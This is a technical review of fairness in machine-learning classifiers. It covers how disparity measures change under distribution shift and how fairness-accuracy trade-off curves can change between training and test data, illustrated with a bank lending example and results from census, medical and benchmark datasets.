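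Cotter and colleagues tested the method on simulated data that are easy to overfit. The task was to distinguish points from two overlapping clouds, using 1,000 inputs that each measured the similarity to one reference point. The constraint was a true positive rate of at least 97%. They compared their method with ordinary constrained training on both parts of the data combined, so both methods had the same total amount of data. Over ten runs, the models trained with separate data came closer to satisfying the constraint on test data but were slightly less accurate. The benefit was largest for a network with 100 hidden units and smallest for a linear model. In experiments on real datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, they also report that constraints held better on new data with their method.

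In contrast, Cherepanova and colleagues had no success when they computed the fairness penalty on held-out X-rays. They used its gradient to update the whole network, so the held-out data became a second training set. Their penalties were also poor surrogates for the AUC difference, which rose slightly even on the held-out data, from 0.007 to between 0.008 and 0.010. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes fine-tuning only the last layer for fairness as a compromise, so that far fewer parameters can overfit. Group thresholds leave even less room for overfitting, since they fit just one number per group.

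Whichever method the bank uses, it needs a third sample to estimate the final disparity, because the second has already influenced the model. If that sample has only 100 people from the smaller group, the estimate can again have a standard deviation of 0.05.

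## When the population changes after training

A bank can measure its classifier's disparity on a large, separate sample and still see a different disparity among the people who later apply. Suppose the classifier accepts everyone with a university degree and rejects everyone else. In the city where the bank collected its data, 30% of each group has a degree, so the disparity is 0. The bank then uses the same classifier in a second city, where 40% of group A and 25% of group B have degrees, so the disparity is 0.15. This increase of 0.15 is the shift gap, and more data from the first city would not reduce it.

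### Kinds of shift

A classifier's decision about a person depends on their features, and in some classifiers on their group, but not on their true label. A fixed classifier's disparity therefore stays the same as long as the distribution of features within each group does. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the condition for the disparity to carry over to a new population. The condition holds if only the relative sizes of the groups change. It also holds if more people default but the records in each group look the same as before, although the error rate then changes.

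The usual names for shifts describe what changes and what stays the same.

- Covariate shift: the features in a group change, but people with the same features and group have the same probability of label 1 as before.
- Label shift: the share of people with label 1 in a group changes, but among people with the same label and group, the features have the same distribution as before.
- A change in the link between group and label: the difference between the groups in the share of people with label 1 grows or shrinks. This can happen under covariate shift, under label shift, or without any change in features.

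The change in degrees could be either covariate shift or label shift. Suppose that in the first city 40% of each group would repay a loan, and that 60% of the people who would repay have a degree, compared with 10% of those who would not. Under label shift, the 60% and 10% stay the same in the second city. Under covariate shift, the probability of repaying stays at 0.80 for people with a degree and 0.23 for people without one.

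| | First city, both groups | Second city, A | Second city, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a degree | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Label shift: share who would repay | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Label shift: true positive rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Covariate shift: share who would repay | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Covariate shift: true positive rate | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The demographic parity disparity is 0.15 either way, but the equalised odds disparity stays at zero under label shift. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that this is true in general. A group's rate of positive decisions is

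(share with label 1) × (true positive rate) + (share with label 0) × (false positive rate).

Label shift leaves the true and false positive rates alone and changes only the shares. A classifier that is better than chance in both groups can therefore have parity before and after the shift only in a special case: the change in the share with label 1, times the difference between the true and false positive rates, must be the same in both groups. In the example the two products are 0.10 and −0.05. (Asiaee and Aryan also remark that parity survives if the share with label 1 changes by the same proportion in every group, but this requires equal false positive rates as well.)

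### Classifiers moved between US states

The most recent tests use census surveys, with one state as the training population and others as the new populations. In September 2026, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, trained income classifiers on Californian records and tested them in 11 other states. They examined the overall rate of positive decisions, which depends on the mix of groups unless the classifier satisfies demographic parity. For example, if the rate is 80% in one group and 40% in the other, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share of the population grows from 0% to 100%.

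With two established fairness methods, the one by Agarwal and colleagues and a recent form of post-processing, the overall rate was lower in states where a larger share of residents was White. If the states had differed only in their racial mix, the rate should have varied little for classifiers trained close to parity. People of the same race therefore probably also differ from state to state in the features that the classifiers use. This kind of change alters the disparity.

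A test from August 2026 is less informative about shift. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* trained models on 20,000 Californian records to predict who has public health insurance, then tested them on 5,000 records from each of eight states, including California. In every state, three existing fairness methods scored very close to an ordinary classifier on equalised odds and true positive rates across five racial groups. Because this includes California, the methods seem to have achieved little even before the population changed. The paper's own method had the best equalised odds result in every state, but it predicted less well in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where coverage rates are very different.

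Both tests follow a design that Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used in *Retiring Adult*. They compiled census data for all fifty states and each year from 2014 to 2018, partly so that researchers could study shift. They trained a gradient boosting model on the income task in one state and tested it in the other 49, with and without group thresholds chosen for racial parity in the training state. The disparity varied widely between states and could move in either direction, and thresholds that gave parity in the training state did not reliably give it in other states.

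Time made much less difference. Ding and colleagues also trained classifiers on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the disparity hardly changed, and classifiers that satisfied parity in 2014 still did so in 2018. This is encouraging for a bank that keeps serving the same market. However, four years is short, and a national average can hide changes in individual states.

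Ding and colleagues also found that applying the fairness method separately in each state helped. One national classifier with one set of group thresholds had an error rate of 0.208 and a disparity of 0.003. Separate classifiers and thresholds for each state lowered the error rate to 0.198, with a national disparity of −0.006. Some of this gain came from the separate classifiers, which were about one percentage point more accurate even without a fairness method.

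### Classifiers moved between hospitals

Schrouff and colleagues studied a network that uses data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the stay will exceed three days. They trained it on patients from general medical, surgical and trauma units and tested it on 10,442 patients from two cardiac units in the same hospital system. The disparity between the sexes rose from 0.002 to 0.016, and the difference in accuracy rose from 1 to 2.7 percentage points, though both remained small. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but this was misleading because the pattern had changed. Patients aged 45 to 64 got less accurate predictions than others in the general units and more accurate ones in the cardiac units.

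A second network, which identifies skin conditions from photographs, did much worse in a new place. On US cases like those in its training data, its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points. (Here a prediction counts as correct if the true condition is among the network's first three guesses.)

To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal diagram of the data. For each variable, they weighted the two populations so that its causes had the same distribution in both, then checked whether the variable still differed. The Colombian patients were older. Three conditions differed in frequency even among people of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed even for the same condition, age and sex. Demographic, label and covariate shift had all happened together. Schrouff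 and colleagues conclude that plausible shifts in medicine are often more complex than existing remedies can handle.

### Bounds on the shift gap

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, limit how far the disparity can rise if the shift itself is limited. Their bound for covariate shift compares how common each set of features is before and after. For a person in group A, let ω be the frequency of that person's features among A in the new population, divided by their frequency among A in the old one. The average of ω over the old population is 1. Write V_A for its variance and β_A for the share of group A that got a yes in the old population, with V_B and β_B defined the same way for group B. Then

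|new disparity| ≤ |old disparity| + √(β_A(1 − β_A)V_A) + √(β_B(1 − β_B)V_B).

Group A's new rate of positive decisions is the average of ω times the decision over the old population, so the change in the rate is the covariance between ω and the decision. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and this product is the square root in the formula. This proof does not use the true labels, so for demographic parity the bound holds even if the shift is not a covariate shift. The bound does require that every kind of person in the new population also existed in the old one.

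In the example with degrees, the square roots are 0.10 for group A and 0.05 for group B, so the bound is 0.15, exactly the new disparity. The bound matches the disparity partly because the two groups' rates moved in opposite directions. If B's rate had risen to 35% instead of falling to 25%, the bound would still be 0.15 but the disparity would be only 0.05. The match also depends on degrees being the only feature. Suppose the share of group A living in the city centre also rises from 50% to 80%, independently of degrees. The rule does not use addresses, so no decision changes, but A's square root rises from 0.10 to 0.30. With many features, the bound can easily become too large to be useful.

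For label shift, Chen and colleagues need only a limit on how much the share with label 1 changes in each group. Call these limits B_A and B_B, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The bound is then

|new disparity| ≤ |old disparity| + B_A |TPR_A − FPR_A| + B_B |TPR_B − FPR_B|.

With the numbers from the table, this is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, which is again 0.15. The difference between TPR and FPR is larger for a more accurate classifier, so its disparity is more sensitive to label shift. A classifier that decides at random has equal TPR and FPR, so label shift would not affect its disparity.

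Chen and colleagues compared both bounds with census data, using linear income classifiers with separate thresholds for men and women. A statistical test suggested that features differed most between states and labels most between years, so they used the covariate bound for moves between states and the label bound for the change from 2014 to 2018. The covariate bound on the disparity was useful only for some pairs of thresholds. The label bound was higher than the real change but of the same order of magnitude. If features and labels shift together, as in the dermatology case, one cannot simply add the two bounds.

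### Scores that move towards the threshold

A shift can also make a surrogate approximate the disparity less accurately. Suppose that half of each group has a score of 1 on the log-odds scale and half has −1. The disparity is 0, and so is its surrogate, which uses a steep sigmoid with w = 16. A recession then lowers the scores of a tenth of group A from 1 to 0.02 and those of a tenth of group B from 1 to −0.02. The disparity rises to 0.1, but the surrogate rises only to 0.016. The approximation gap therefore grows from 0 on the training data to 0.084 on the new data. The bound for nearly binary surrogates also becomes looser, because more people now score near the threshold.

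The number of people near the threshold matters even without a surrogate, because small changes in their features can reverse their decisions. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, compute the largest disparity in any population within a given distance of the observed one, where distance measures how far people's features would have to move. In the simplest version, each person's features can move only up to a fixed distance. If moves that small could get 8% of group A accepted who are now rejected, and 6% of group B rejected who are now accepted, the disparity can rise by 0.14.

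To prove bounds on this worst case, Ehyaei and colleagues assume that the share of people within a small distance of the boundary is at most proportional to that distance. This rules out a large cluster of people exactly on the boundary, whom a tiny shift could move across it together. They also keep everyone's group and label fixed, so their bounds do not cover label shift.

### When data from the new population are available

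A bank that knows its applicants' groups can measure its disparity in a new city as soon as it has made enough decisions there, without waiting years to see who repays. It can then choose new group thresholds by counting decisions among the new applicants, which removes the shift gap except for sampling error.

Asiaee and Aryan's method for label shift also estimates the most accurate thresholds without labels from the new population. It first estimates the share of each group with label 1, which we call q. In the example with degrees, the bank knows that the true and false positive rates are 0.6 and 0.1. If it sees that 40% of group A has a degree, it can solve 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.4 to get q = 0.6. The method then adds a constant to the log-odds of everyone in the group to account for the change in how common label 1 is. In group A, this raises a score of 0.5 to 0.69. Finally, the method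 sets group thresholds for parity on the corrected scores.

Asiaee and Aryan tested this on Adult, after resampling the data to change the share with label 1 in each group. When the new shares were 0.20 and 0.25, the method reduced the disparity from 0.149 to 0.004 and raised the error rate from 0.145 to 0.150. When they were 0.15 and 0.40, the disparity fell from 0.189 to 0.013, and the error rate rose from 0.154 to 0.179. Removing the disparity therefore reduced accuracy more when the shares were further apart. The unadjusted classifier used no fairness method, so the comparison does not show how much of the original disparity came from the shift. Yao and colleagues found a disparity of 0.18 for such a classifier on Adult without any shift.

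Correcting the scores did little to improve parity. On simulated data, the disparity was 0.106 without any adjustment, 0.023 with new thresholds on the old scores, and 0.020 with the full method. Adding the same constant to every score in a group leaves the ranking unchanged, so if the bank wants to accept 30% of the group, it accepts the same people either way. The correction matters for choosing how many people to accept. The full method made about two more errors per hundred people than the unadjusted classifier, and it raised the equalised odds disparity from 0.03 to about 0.15.

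If the bank can't use group thresholds, it can retrain with weights that make the old data resemble the new population. The weight is the ratio ω from the bound for covariate shift. In the example, the weights in group A are 1.33 for people with a degree and 0.86 for people without one. In group B, they are 0.83 and 1.07. With these weights, the old rule has a disparity of 0.15 on the training data, so a fairness penalty or constraint can reduce that disparity. The method requires features and group membership from the new population, but no labels. It also assumes that people with the same features and group have the same probability of label 1 as before.

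The weights also add noise. A weighted sample of n people is roughly as informative as an unweighted sample of n/(1 + V) people, where V is the variance of the weights. In the example, this reduces the effective sample size by less than 5%. But if 1% of the training data represents 30% of the new population, each of those people has a weight of 30, and 10,000 weighted records are about as informative as 1,050 unweighted ones. V also appears in Chen and colleagues' bound, so reweighting is least reliable for the shifts that can raise the disparity most.

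One compromise is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a weight of 30 becomes about 5.5. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between correcting the shift and limiting the noise. The best power depends on unknowns such as the size of the shift and the accuracy of the estimated ratios.

### Preparing for an unknown population

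The bank sometimes has to choose its classifier before it has any data from the new population. Taturyan and colleagues offer a guarantee that holds if only the group shares change. They train 30 logistic regressions, each on data reweighted to a different mix of groups, and combine their scores. They choose the weights on the scores by solving a convex optimisation problem, so that the overall rate of positive decisions stays close to a target for every mix in a chosen range. The user supplies only the range and the target.

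Such a shift would not change the disparity, so the extra benefit is a stable overall rate. The guarantee also applies to mean scores, not to decisions made with a threshold. In the test across 11 states, the combined classifier stayed closest to its target rate, but it still deviated somewhat because more than the racial mix had changed. Taturyan and colleagues found that its accuracy was usually competitive, but on the Adult dataset it lost more accuracy than the other methods when the demographic parity disparity had to be small.

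Worst-case training covers more kinds of shift. *f-FERM* (Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn, 2023) starts from a table with the share of all people in each combination of group and decision. Under parity, each entry equals the group's share times the decision's overall share. The fairness penalty measures how far the table is from these products, for example by the mutual information between group and decision. The penalty is a surrogate because the table is computed from the model's scores rather than its decisions. In the worst-case version, the entries may change by up to δ, and training minimises cross-entropy plus the largest penalty that such a change can produce.

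Finding that largest penalty is hard in general, so Baharlouei and colleagues use two shortcuts.

- For small shifts, they approximate the penalty by a linear function. This adds a term proportional to δ and to the size of the penalty's gradient.
- For larger shifts, they raise every entry of the actual table by δ and lower every entry of the product by δ, which gives a simple formula. With two equal groups at parity, half of each accepted, and δ = 0.05, the entries of 0.25 become 0.30 and 0.20. The first set adds up to 1.2 and the second to 0.8, so no real population could look like this and the formula is overly pessimistic.

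Baharlouei and colleagues trained classifiers on data from California or Texas to a fairness violation of 0.02 and tested them in all 50 states. The version for large shifts kept the disparity lower on average, while the one for small shifts was more accurate. They recommend choosing between the two based on whether fairness or accuracy matters more. Neither version needs data from the new population, but the user has to guess δ, and a larger guess protects against changes that may never happen.

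In another experiment, they recorded the wrong sex for up to 20% of the people in Adult and trained every model to 80% accuracy. Both versions had a smaller disparity on test data than earlier methods, and the version for small shifts did best. This tests robustness to bad records more than to a changed population. With two equal groups and 20% of the records wrong, a true disparity of 0.05 appears as 0.03 in the training data.

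*Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the model's weights during training. It starts from the fact that the difference between the groups' mean scores in the new population is at most the old difference plus the change in each group's mean. These changes cannot be measured without new data, so the paper penalises the largest rise in each group's mean score that a small change in the network's weights can cause. To a first approximation, this rise is the maximum size of the weight change times the length of the gradient of the group's mean score. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as usual.

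To justify this, Jiang and colleagues show that for any shift, some change in the weights has the same effect on the average loss. But the two effects need to match only in average loss, and the change in weights may have to be large. Robustness to small weight changes therefore does not guarantee parity in any particular new population. The penalty also acts on mean scores, so the approximation gap remains.

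The experiments tested the method on census data, with groups defined by sex, and measured the disparity in actual decisions. The table shows results for the income task, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Error, 2016 to 2018 | Disparity, 2016 to 2018 | Error, Michigan to California | Disparity, Michigan to California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.223 | 0.033 | 0.244 | 0.052 |
| Penalty on mean scores | 0.223 | 0.021 | 0.245 | 0.029 |
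| Second model that guesses the group | 0.241 | 0.024 | 0.266 | 0.010 |
| Penalty on mean scores and on weight changes | 0.225 | 0.014 | 0.254 | 0.014 |

Adding the penalty on weight changes to the ordinary penalty cut the disparity by a third in the comparison over time and by half in the comparison between states. It also added about two errors per thousand people in the first comparison and nine in the second. Between states, the method with a second model had a slightly smaller disparity still, but the difference was within the margin of error and that method made more errors. In the comparison over time, even the network without a fairness term had a disparity below 0.05, so that test was not demanding.

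Jiang and colleagues' method lost its advantage as the shift grew. They also created artificial shifts in Adult by drawing the training and test sets from different parts of the data. Under the mildest shift, their method had a disparity of 0.004, compared with 0.008 for the method with a second model. Under the strongest shift, their method had the larger disparity, 0.018 compared with 0.013. They attribute this to the linear approximation, which is accurate only for small changes. Baharlouei and colleagues' version for small shifts relies on the same kind of approximation.

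## Trade-off curves that change between training and test

A bank may not know how much accuracy to give up for a lower disparity. It can train a series of classifiers that balance the two differently, plot them as a trade-off curve and choose one. Using a different threshold for each group can produce such a curve from a single set of scores, but many methods build it during training. These methods look for the best trade-offs between cross-entropy and a fairness penalty on the training data. The bank needs good trade-offs between error rate and disparity among new applicants, and a model on the training curve may not provide one. Two neighbouring models may even change order, so that the one with the lower penalty in training has the higher disparity at test time.

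### How training produces a curve

The simplest method minimises cross-entropy + λ × fairness penalty for each λ on a list. This weighted sum cannot reach every point on the trade-off curve. For example, if three models have error rates of 0.15, 0.19 and 0.20 and disparities of 0.20, 0.08 and 0, no λ gives the second model the lowest error + λ × disparity. On a plot of error against disparity, the method finds only the points that a straight line can touch from below, so it skips any stretch of the curve that bulges away from the origin.

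Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, replace the sum with a weighted maximum, known as the Chebyshev objective. They rescale the cross-entropy and the penalty so that each runs from about 0 to 1, then minimise

max{(1 − λ) × cross-entropy, λ × penalty}.

Rescaling the errors and disparities of the three models in the same way gives (0, 1), (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 0). At λ = 0.5, the maximum is 0.4 for the middle model and 0.5 for the other two, so the Chebyshev objective selects the middle model. It does so for any λ between 0.44 and 0.71. With a suitable λ, the objective can reach every point on the curve. It can also return a model that has the same error as another but a higher disparity, or the same disparity but a higher error, so the user still has to remove such models. Evenly spaced values of λ tend to produce clusters of similar models, which is why Wei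 and Niethammer space them on a logarithmic scale.

*Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2020) points out that users cannot tell from the λ in a weighted sum where on the curve the model will land. Under the Chebyshev objective, the two weighted losses are usually equal at the minimum, so λ sets the ratio between the unweighted losses. Other methods steer the model towards a requested ratio step by step.

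These methods build on multiple-gradient descent, which moves the parameters in a direction that lowers both losses. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (1, 0) for the cross-entropy and (0, 2) for the penalty. The method takes the shortest weighted average of the two, which is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 2) = (0.8, 0.4). Subtracting 0.1 times this vector from the parameters lowers each loss by about 0.08. The method stops when no direction lowers both losses, which can happen anywhere on the trade-off curve. Exact Pareto Optimal (EPO) search also steers the losses towards the requested ratio.

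CPT, the method of Du and colleagues, starts by lowering only the loss that is too high for the requested ratio. Once the ratio is nearly right, it lowers both losses and a measure of how far the actual ratio is from the requested one. It computes the update direction from the running averages of past gradients described earlier, ignoring the gradients of parameters with small values, which Du and colleagues regard as mostly noise.

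All these methods train a new model for each preference. Navon and colleagues instead train a hypernetwork, a network that takes the preference as input and outputs the parameters of another network, the classifier. Each training step draws a random preference, generates a classifier for it and updates the hypernetwork to improve that classifier. Afterwards, the user can get a classifier for any preference without further training.

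On Adult, training a hypernetwork with weighted sums took 1.1 minutes, compared with 9 minutes for ten separate weighted-sum models. The hypernetwork also had a higher hypervolume, which measures how much of the plot a curve covers (0.658 compared with 0.628). But it scored only 0.29 for matching the requested ratios, where 1 is perfect. Ten separate EPO models scored 0.73, although their hypervolume was lower, at 0.608. A set of models can therefore form a good curve without matching the ratios the user requested. Navon and colleagues computed both measures from losses, not from decisions. In Sakata and Fukuchi's comparison, which used decisions, such a network came last.

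### Three models that change places

Even if a curve traces the trade-off between losses exactly, it may not show the trade-off between the accuracy and fairness of the model's decisions. Suppose the training data contain ten people from group A, six of whom have label 1, and ten from group B, three of whom have label 1. A bank compares three models.

- The sharp model gives everyone a score of 0.9 or 0.1. It wrongly accepts one person in group A and wrongly rejects one in group B.
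- The middle model gives everyone 0.8 or 0.2. It wrongly rejects one person in group A and wrongly accepts one in group B.
- The flat model gives everyone 0.55 or 0.45 and makes no errors.

The penalty in the table is the difference between the groups' mean scores.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Penalty | Error rate | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.325 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 0.362 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
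| Flat | 0.598 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The cross-entropy rises and the penalty falls from top to bottom, so all three models lie on the trade-off curve of losses. Minimizing a weighted sum of the two would select the sharp model for λ below 0.11, the flat model for λ above about 7.9, and the middle model in between.

The trade-off is different when measured on the decisions. The middle model dominates the sharp one, with the same error rate and a much smaller disparity. The middle and flat models switch places on the curve. A bank that raises λ from 1 to 10 to get a fairer classifier moves from the middle model to the flat one, which makes no errors but has three times the disparity. The flat model has a small penalty because its scores are all close to 0.5, which brings the group means together without changing any decision.

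This already happens on the training data, so the approximation gap causes it. New data can reorder the points further. Suppose two models have true disparities of 0.04 and 0.06, and we estimate each on test data with an independent error of standard deviation 0.05. The estimates will be in the wrong order 39% of the time. Testing both models on the same people makes this less likely, but many published curves have points much closer together than 0.02.

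### Requested and actual trade-offs on Jigsaw and BiasBios

Du and colleagues tested whether models follow the requested preference on new data. They trained on cross-entropy and a fairness loss for equalised odds, then measured accuracy and the equalised odds disparity. One task was recognising toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset, with four racial groups. The disparity is the sum of the distances between each group's true and false positive rates and the overall rates, so it can be larger than a difference between two groups.

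The table gives test results in percentage points, calculated from the changes Du and colleagues report. A 2:1 ratio sets a target fairness loss twice as large as the cross-entropy, which favours accuracy, while 1:3 favours fairness.

| Requested ratio | Weighted sum: accuracy | Weighted sum: disparity | EPO: accuracy | EPO: disparity | CPT: accuracy | CPT: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
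| 2:1 | 74.83 | 7.40 | 73.94 | 4.92 | 73.20 | 7.86 |
| 3:2 | 74.42 | 6.70 | 74.43 | 5.30 | 72.53 | 5.28 |
| 1:1 | 74.35 | 5.86 | 73.63 | 6.69 | 72.09 | 3.47 |
| 2:3 | 74.20 | 5.13 | 73.66 | 5.08 | 71.39 | 2.81 |
| 1:2 | 74.05 | 5.14 | 73.38 | 4.84 | 70.78 | 2.58 |
| 1:3 | 50.80 | 0.11 | 73.09 | 5.54 | 69.80 | 2.55 |

CPT's results stayed in the requested order throughout. Compared with equal preference, a 2:1 preference raised accuracy by 1.11 points and disparity by 4.39, while a 1:3 preference lowered them by 2.29 and 0.92. Going from 1:2 to 1:3 lowered accuracy by almost a point but disparity by only 0.03.

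In training, EPO reached lower losses than CPT for the two preferences that favour accuracy, but it did not follow the preferences that strongly favour fairness. On test data, EPO's disparity was highest at equal preference, so shifting the preference towards either accuracy or fairness would have given a fairer model. The weighted sum worked well until the 1:3 preference, where its accuracy fell by 23.55 points to about the level of guessing. Its disparity there was almost zero, as it is for any classifier that gives everyone the same prediction.

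A curve can keep the right order and still be poor. For example, the weighted sum at 2:3 was both more accurate and fairer than CPT at 2:1 and at 3:2. Du and colleagues write that EPO was less fair than CPT on test data for these two preferences, but by their disparity figures it was much fairer at 2:1 and about equal at 3:2. CPT's advantage on Jigsaw is at the fair end of the curve, where it reached lower disparities than the other two methods did with a usable classifier. The experiments used four random seeds, but the published results have no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be noise.

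Results on BiasBios, a set of short biographies, show how much the choice of measure matters. The task is to recognise five medical occupations, and the groups are men and women. At 1:3, the weighted sum had an accuracy of 90.63% and a disparity of 7.38, better than four of CPT's six models on both measures. Yet the weighted sum came last in Du and colleagues' comparison of hypervolume on test data, with 0.29 against 0.54 for CPT. The reference point for this hypervolume is the largest value of each loss, so the hypervolume measures the curve of losses. A bank that used it to choose between the methods would reject the one whose decisions were better over most of the range.

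Du and colleagues also looked at single occupations, using ten men and ten women from each and repeating the exercise three times. For surgeons, moving from 2:1 to 1:2 lowered the true positive rate from 0.50 for men and 0.40 for women to 0.10 for both. The rates became equal, but the model now missed 90% of the surgeons. A point on a trade-off curve doesn't show this, because it includes only the difference between the rates.

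### Curves in federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations, called clients, train a model together without pooling their data. Their populations differ, so each client has its own trade-off curve. In *PraFFL* (Ye, Kou and Tang, 2024), clients share the early layers of a network, and each has a private hypernetwork that generates the remaining layers from a preference. The paper trains with the Chebyshev objective on cross-entropy and a fairness loss related to covariance, but on test data it measures the error rate and a version of the demographic parity disparity.

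This version is the largest difference between any group's rate of positive decisions and the overall rate. With two groups, it equals the difference between their rates multiplied by the larger group's share of the data. If the groups are equal in size, a reported value of 0.05 therefore means that their rates differ by 0.10.

For a person with group a (1 or 0) and score s, the fairness loss is

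[(a − ā)(s − s̄)]²,

where ā and s̄ are averages over the data. Taken literally, the formula squares each person's term before averaging, and the loss is then zero only if everyone gets the same score. Suppose half of each of two equal groups scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1. The covariance and the disparity are both zero, but the loss is 0.5² × 0.4² = 0.04. If the software averages before it squares, the loss is the squared covariance, which fits the paper's description better. Even then, it can be zero while the disparity is large.

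*Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Ye and Tang, 2025) introduces a second method, HetPFL. Its formula for the fairness loss has no square, so the average is a signed covariance. The Chebyshev objective never penalises negative values, however large the disparity in that direction.

HetPFL learns which preferences to train on, favouring those that add most to the hypervolume, because some ratios of losses do not occur anywhere on a client's curve. It also combines the clients' hypernetworks into one for the pooled data, which needs its own curve because parity at each client does not imply parity overall. Suppose one client has 80 applicants from group A and 20 from group B and accepts 80% of each group, while another has 20 from group A and 80 from group B and accepts 20% of each. Both clients have parity, but together they accept 68% of group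 A and 32% of group B.

The next table compares hypervolumes on the pooled data, using a reference point where error rate and disparity are both 1. A classifier that gives everyone the same decision then has a hypervolume of 1 minus its error rate.

| Dataset | Same decision for all | Best older method | PraFFL, first paper | PraFFL, second paper | HetPFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | about 0.55 | 0.564 | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.626 |
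| Bank | about 0.88 | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| Adult | about 0.76 | 0.783 | 0.828 | 0.750 | 0.846 |

On Bank, every method's hypervolume is within 0.02 of that of a classifier that doesn't use the data, so a value near 0.9 is less impressive than it looks. PraFFL's result on Adult fell from 0.828 in the first paper to 0.750 in the second. This change is larger than most of the differences between methods, though different training settings may explain it. PraFFL and HetPFL also contribute 1,000 models each, and adding a model can raise the hypervolume but never lower it.

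Ye and colleagues give two reasons why their curves on COMPAS and Bank fall short of the best possible. The training and test data do not have exactly the same distribution, and the two losses are not equivalent to the error rate and the disparity. The first problem is probably a sampling gap rather than a change in the population, since the training and test data come from the same datasets. For future work, they suggest regularisation or better data sampling to address the first problem, and closer approximations of the error rate and the disparity to address the second. They do not measure how much each problem contributes.

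Ye and Tang observed this mismatch when they drew a line from each of 1,000 preferences to the error rate and disparity of the resulting model. On a synthetic dataset some of the lines crossed, so a small shift in preference towards fairness could produce a less fair model. They attribute this mainly to the difference between the losses and the metrics, but HetPFL still trains on losses of the same kind. It also uses them to choose which preferences to train on, so it may concentrate on parts of the curve that add little when measured on the model's decisions. *APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) instead combines a method for exploring the curve with a hyperbolic-tangent approximation of demographic parity, as Padh and colleagues had done in 2020.

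To choose a remedy, one can order the models on the training data first by their surrogate losses and then by their error and disparity, which takes little compute. If the two orders differ, the surrogates are the cause, and regularisation will not reliably help. If they match and the order changes only on test data, a closer surrogate will not help.

### Models that leave the curve

When training exactly minimises a weighted sum of average loss and a fairness penalty, the resulting model lies on the trade-off curve between the two. The same model can be dominated when models are compared on other measures. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) plots the average loss for men against the average loss for women. On these axes, a model is on the Pareto front if no other model lowers the loss for one group without raising it for the other.

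They trained logistic regression to predict employment on three samples of US census data. Their penalty measured individual fairness, which asks for similar predictions for similar people. As they raised its weight from 10⁻⁶ to about 0.3, the models moved well away from the front in all three samples, meaning that other models would have predicted better for both men and women.

The penalty may still have worked, because the models that predict better for both groups may be less fair by the chosen metric. Whether to accept worse predictions for both groups in return for a better value of the fairness metric is a moral question that cannot be settled from the curve. Tanji and colleagues' method, BADR, rules out that exchange. It trains on a weighted average of the groups' losses and chooses the weights that give the best fairness metric, so its solutions stay on the front. With BADR, the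 bank may be unable to reach a disparity of 0.05, if every model that does so predicts worse for both groups than some other model. The experiment concerns individual fairness and the groups' losses, so it is not direct evidence that penalised models are dominated in error rate and disparity.

Limited data can also move a model away from the intended trade-off. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies this for linear regression with two groups, where unfairness is the difference between the groups' prediction errors. A planner picks a weight for each group, and the model with the lowest weighted error is a point on the trade-off curve. A model estimated from a sample always has an equal or higher weighted error, but one group's error can fall while the other's rises. Suppose the weights are equal and the best model has errors of 0.20 and 0.30.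 An estimated model with errors of 0.19 and 0.33 has a weighted error only 0.01 higher, but the difference between the groups grows from 0.10 to 0.14.

Fallah and colleagues bound the distance between the estimated and intended points along the entire curve at once. The bound shrinks as one over the square root of the group sizes, so halving it takes four times as much data from each group. They also find that when the relation between features and outcomes differs greatly across groups, the planner should collect data from similar numbers of people in each, even if one group has a much larger weight.

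### Confidence intervals for the achievable curve

In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) estimate the smallest disparity that a type of model can achieve at each level of accuracy. They train one network that takes the penalty weight λ as an extra input, drawing a new random λ at each training step. They measure the accuracy and disparity of the network's actual decisions on held-out calibration data and compute confidence intervals.

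To find the upper limit, suppose that for some λ the network has an accuracy of 0.82 and a disparity of 0.08 on 10% of the Adult data, about 3,265 men and 1,619 women. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives 97.5% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 0.80, and McDiarmid's inequality gives 97.5% confidence that the true disparity is at most 0.12. (Taufiq and colleagues use a different method for the disparity, but the principle is the same.) Both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence, so we can be that confident that the network achieves a disparity of 0.12 or less at an accuracy of at least 0.80, and therefore that such a trade-off is achievable.

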